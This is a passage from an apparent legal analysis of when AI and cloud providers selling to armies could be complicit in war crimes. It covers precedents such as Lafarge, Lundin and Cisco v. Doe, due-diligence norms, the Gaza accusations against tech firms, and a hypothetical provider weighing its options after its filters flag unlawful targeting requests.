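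Financing terrorism is a separate offence from complicity, because the prosecution need not connect the money to any particular murder. French judges are still investigating Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity, a charge that France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, revived in 2021. The court held that an accomplice need not share the killers' aims, and that knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose could be enough. A state's army has lawful purposes too, so a prosecutor would need to show that an AI company selling to it knew of crimes by the units the company was helping.

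Ian Lundin, the former chairman of Lundin Oil, and Alex Schneiter, its former chief executive, are on trial in Sweden for complicity in war crimes during Sudan's second civil war. Prosecutors say the company asked Sudan's government to put the military in charge of security at an oilfield, and ThePrint reports the allegation that the company knew this would mean seizing the area by force. According to the prosecution, Sudanese forces then bombed the area from the air, killed civilians and burned villages. Both men deny the charges.

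The trial, the longest in Swedish history, opened in September 2023 and closed on 28 May 2026. Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026) reports that prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. The court expects to rule in late December 2026, more than 20 years after the events. A conviction would show that a company can be complicit through what it asks an army to do, even if it supplies nothing. An AI company would run a similar risk if it asked an army to secure the site of a new data centre, knowing the soldiers would drive out the people living there.

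Victims have lost one of their main ways to sue in the United States. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement said that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that allowed China to identify and arrest them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. The Court held that judges may not create new rights to sue under that statute, so nobody can sue under it for aiding such violations. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act covers someone who "subjects" a person to torture, but not someone who helps the torturer.

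*The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that some companies may now have an incentive to profit from abuses abroad. The Court removed a remedy but did not find that Cisco had acted lawfully, and it left prosecutors and foreign courts free to act.

### Knowledge on a closed network

The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. An executive who did not know of a crime but should have does not meet this definition. When an army runs its own copy of a model on a closed network, the provider's executives usually know only that the army is at war and uses the model for certain kinds of work. An accomplice need not know every detail of the crime, but a general suspicion that any army at war will break the law somewhere does not count as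 knowledge.

Even so, information reaches the provider in other ways. An engineer at the army's headquarters may see the target lists. An officer may ask the company to remove a safeguard, and explain why. A journalist may publish documents naming the unit, the product and the harm.

The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, points out in *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) that a company can investigate a claim about a specific product, customer and harm more easily than a claim that its services do harm in general. A specific claim also does more to establish that the company knew of the harm, since an executive can honestly doubt a vague accusation but not documents that the company's own inquiry has confirmed.

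Looking at as little as possible is a bad way for a provider to avoid liability, though some lawyers might advise it because an executive who never learns of a crime cannot knowingly assist it. It is bad advice partly because many national courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as equivalent to knowing it. If crimes come to light, an executive who read weekly reports of suspicious requests can show what the company did in response, while one who told the monitoring team to stop sending the reports has to explain that instruction.

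A provider becomes liable by continuing to help a customer after learning of its crime, not by monitoring alone. Monitoring is therefore dangerous mainly for a provider that does not intend to act on the results. A log entry that nobody has opened does not give executives knowledge in the criminal sense, though it could support a civil claim that the company was negligent.

Logs are also evidence that may prove guilt or show that the company acted promptly. Destroying evidence in an ICC case is an offence under Article 70 of the Rome Statute. The Prosecutor's draft policy says the Office may ask for evidence to be preserved voluntarily before an investigation opens.

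On classified networks, the customer will often refuse to let the provider read individual requests. The provider can still ask for monthly counts of targeting requests, or for an audit by staff with security clearances. If the customer refuses both, the provider knows before signing that it will depend on the press to learn about misuse.

### Due diligence and the ICRC's advice

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set broader responsibilities for companies than criminal law does. Under the principles, a company should identify the harm its business may do to people's rights, act on the findings, track the results and report on them. A company that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop doing so. If its services are only directly linked to a customer's abuse, it should use whatever influence it has over the customer,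 and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

In war, the Principles call for heightened due diligence, which covers the conflict as well as the customer. A provider would ask who is fighting, which units will use the model, how the service might change the fighting, and which events should trigger a new review. The Global Network Initiative recommends examining a government's human rights record before selling to it, because the company may not be able to see how its product is used afterwards. The Initiative's civil society experts want contracts to let a company leave if the customer breaks the contract's terms or international law. The Initiative also advises extra care when a company provides specialised support staff, because of the roles those staff may end up playing.

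Due diligence does not always lead a provider to withdraw its services. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the internet company Cloudflare defended Ukrainian government websites but resisted calls to cut off Russia, so that Russians could still reach outside information.

The ICRC similarly encourages technology companies to assess how armies might use their products and to avoid contributing to violations. An earlier ICRC advisory told them to monitor wartime use closely, according to Digital Watch's *ICRC calls on tech companies to safeguard civilians in conflict zones*. The Record adds that voluntary measures should not disrupt critical services such as healthcare and humanitarian aid. A company that cuts off a whole government because of one unit's crimes could therefore go against this advice.

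The ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) warns states not to rely on their suppliers for legal compliance, because the obligation to respect IHL ultimately rests with states and because companies may be bad at interpreting the Geneva Conventions. Companies can still be asked to avoid contributing to violations, since a provider can refuse to help bomb a refugee camp without judging whether each strike is proportionate.

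| Rule | Whom it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on aiding international crimes | Individuals, and companies under some national laws | Binding, with criminal penalties |
| Sanctions and bans on financing terrorism | Individuals and companies | Binding |
| IHL | Warring parties, and people whose conduct is connected with the conflict | Binding |
| French vigilance law of 2017 | Very large companies | Binding, but concerns their own operations, subsidiaries and suppliers |
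| UN Guiding Principles | All companies | Not binding |
| ICRC advice | Technology companies | Not binding |

The Guiding Principles deliberately speak of a state's "duty" to protect human rights and a company's "responsibility" to respect them. Laws that turn this responsibility into a legal duty mostly concern a company's suppliers, because the drafters had mines and clothing factories in mind. The European Union's due diligence directive of 2024, which does not apply yet, also covers some later stages such as distribution and transport, but not what the customer does with the product. Selling AI to an army therefore falls largely outside these laws, although criminal law and sanctions still apply.

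### The charges over Gaza

The most serious public accusations of complicity against cloud and AI companies concern Gaza. In mid-2025 Francesca Albanese, the UN's independent expert on the occupied Palestinian territories, reported to the Human Rights Council that companies were profiting from what she called an economy of genocide. She accused Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon of giving Israel's government wide access to cloud and AI technology. She also found reasonable grounds to believe Palantir had supplied technology for automated military decisions. She urged the ICC and national courts to investigate executives and companies. Israel rejected the report as baseless, and the United States sanctioned her.

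The companies deny the central charge or say they cannot see what their customers do. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After *The Guardian* reported that August on the recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, Microsoft said it had never been aware of such surveillance, and it later withdrew some services. Google says its contract with Israel is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. Palantir denies any part in Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that reportedly suggested people and buildings to bomb. Amazon has said little except that it offers its cloud to customers wherever they are.

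The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* compares Microsoft, Anthropic and Palantir, which it says had similar warning signs but responded differently. It focuses less on legal risk, which large companies can hire lawyers to defend against, than on whether companies follow the UN Guiding Principles. Amnesty International USA extends this demand to the whole supply chain, from companies that train the most advanced models to those that only store data.

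No court has found any of the accused companies or their executives complicit. To convict an executive, a court would first have to establish the crime. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies, but a commission's report is not a conviction. The prosecution would then have to show that the company's service contributed to the crime and that the executive knew of it. At the ICC, it would also have to show that the executive acted with the purpose of facilitating the crime or knew that a group intended to commit it.

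Microsoft's case shows how one of these elements can be present without another. If analysts used the stored calls to choose people to bomb unlawfully, the storage may well have contributed to a crime, but Microsoft says it did not know about the surveillance. Its executives would have been in a much weaker position if they had continued the service unchanged after the company's own inquiry supported parts of the press report. The Guiding Principles set a lower threshold, under which a detailed press report is reason enough to investigate.

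### P learns of a crime

In the example, A's army uses provider P's model in the shared cloud region in state H. Suppose P's filters flag 30 of 200,000 requests in one month. In each flagged request, officers of one unit gave the model the home addresses of enemy officers' families and asked it to rank the homes for air strikes. Deliberately bombing those families would be a war crime. A's law and P's contract both forbid P from suspending the service.

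Nobody at P has the relevant knowledge until a person reads the flagged requests. Once a reviewer sends them to the chief executive and P confirms that they are real, P gives any further help knowing what that unit is doing. The chief executive could argue before the ICC that P kept the service running only to obey A's law. That argument might defeat a charge under Article 25(3)(c), but it would be weak against a charge under Article 25(3)(d) or under French or British law.

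A's law would not excuse the chief executive either. The Rome Statute recognises duress only when someone faces a threat of death or serious bodily harm, so the threat of a fine or a lawsuit is not enough. A contract is an even weaker excuse, since courts in most countries will not enforce a promise to help commit a crime, though A's own courts might. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) notes that some American government contracts require essential services even during crises. It suggests that companies ask public-sector customers to cover harm from the customer's own use, though US agencies rarely agree. Such a promise could cover P's damages, but an executive could still go to prison.

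P's options depend on where the model runs.

| Step | Model in H's cloud region | Copy on A's closed network |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to A's commanders and military lawyers | Possible | Possible |
| Take P's engineers off targeting work | Possible, unless A detains them | Possible, unless A detains them |
| Block only the unlawful use | Possible | Only if A installs the change |
| Stop updates and support | Possible | Possible |
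| Close the account | Possible, in breach of A's law | Not possible |
| Keep records and inform prosecutors | Possible | Only for what P's staff have seen |

A complaint is the natural first step, because A's commanders have their own duty to prevent war crimes and may not know what the unit is doing. But if the commanders ordered the strikes, A's police could arrest P's six engineers at A's headquarters, so P should get them out before it complains. The two who send coordinates at night face the greatest risk by staying, because they may be guilty of a war crime themselves if they pass on a family's address knowing what it is.

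Blocking the unlawful requests affects 0.015 per cent of A's use and leaves any hospitals and relief workers on the same service unaffected, as the ICRC recommends. A may call this a forbidden restriction, but P can answer that no lawful order covers those requests. P should tell A about the block, since secretly altering the model would look like sabotage. If the officers rephrase their requests to get around the filter, P can close their unit's account. If the whole army then helps the unit evade the ban, P can close the army's account too.

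Closing the account breaks A's law, and P may lose its business there. It does not expose P's staff to lawful attack by A. P could also ask its home state, N, to prohibit the service. A prohibition would not release P from A's law, but it might release P from the contract if the contract covers changes in the law and government action, as Hickey and colleagues recommend.

P should keep the 30 requests, whatever else it does. Under the ICC Prosecutor's draft policy, the Office may rely on information from private companies when deciding whether to begin an examination. A may have made the requests state secrets, so P would be safer handing them over from N, after checking that N's law allows it. Reporting the crime does not make up for continuing to assist it.

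If A runs its own copy and nobody at P knew of the crimes when P delivered it, the delivery did not make anyone at P an accomplice. But someone at P could become an accomplice if P sent that unit an update after the report reached the chief executive.
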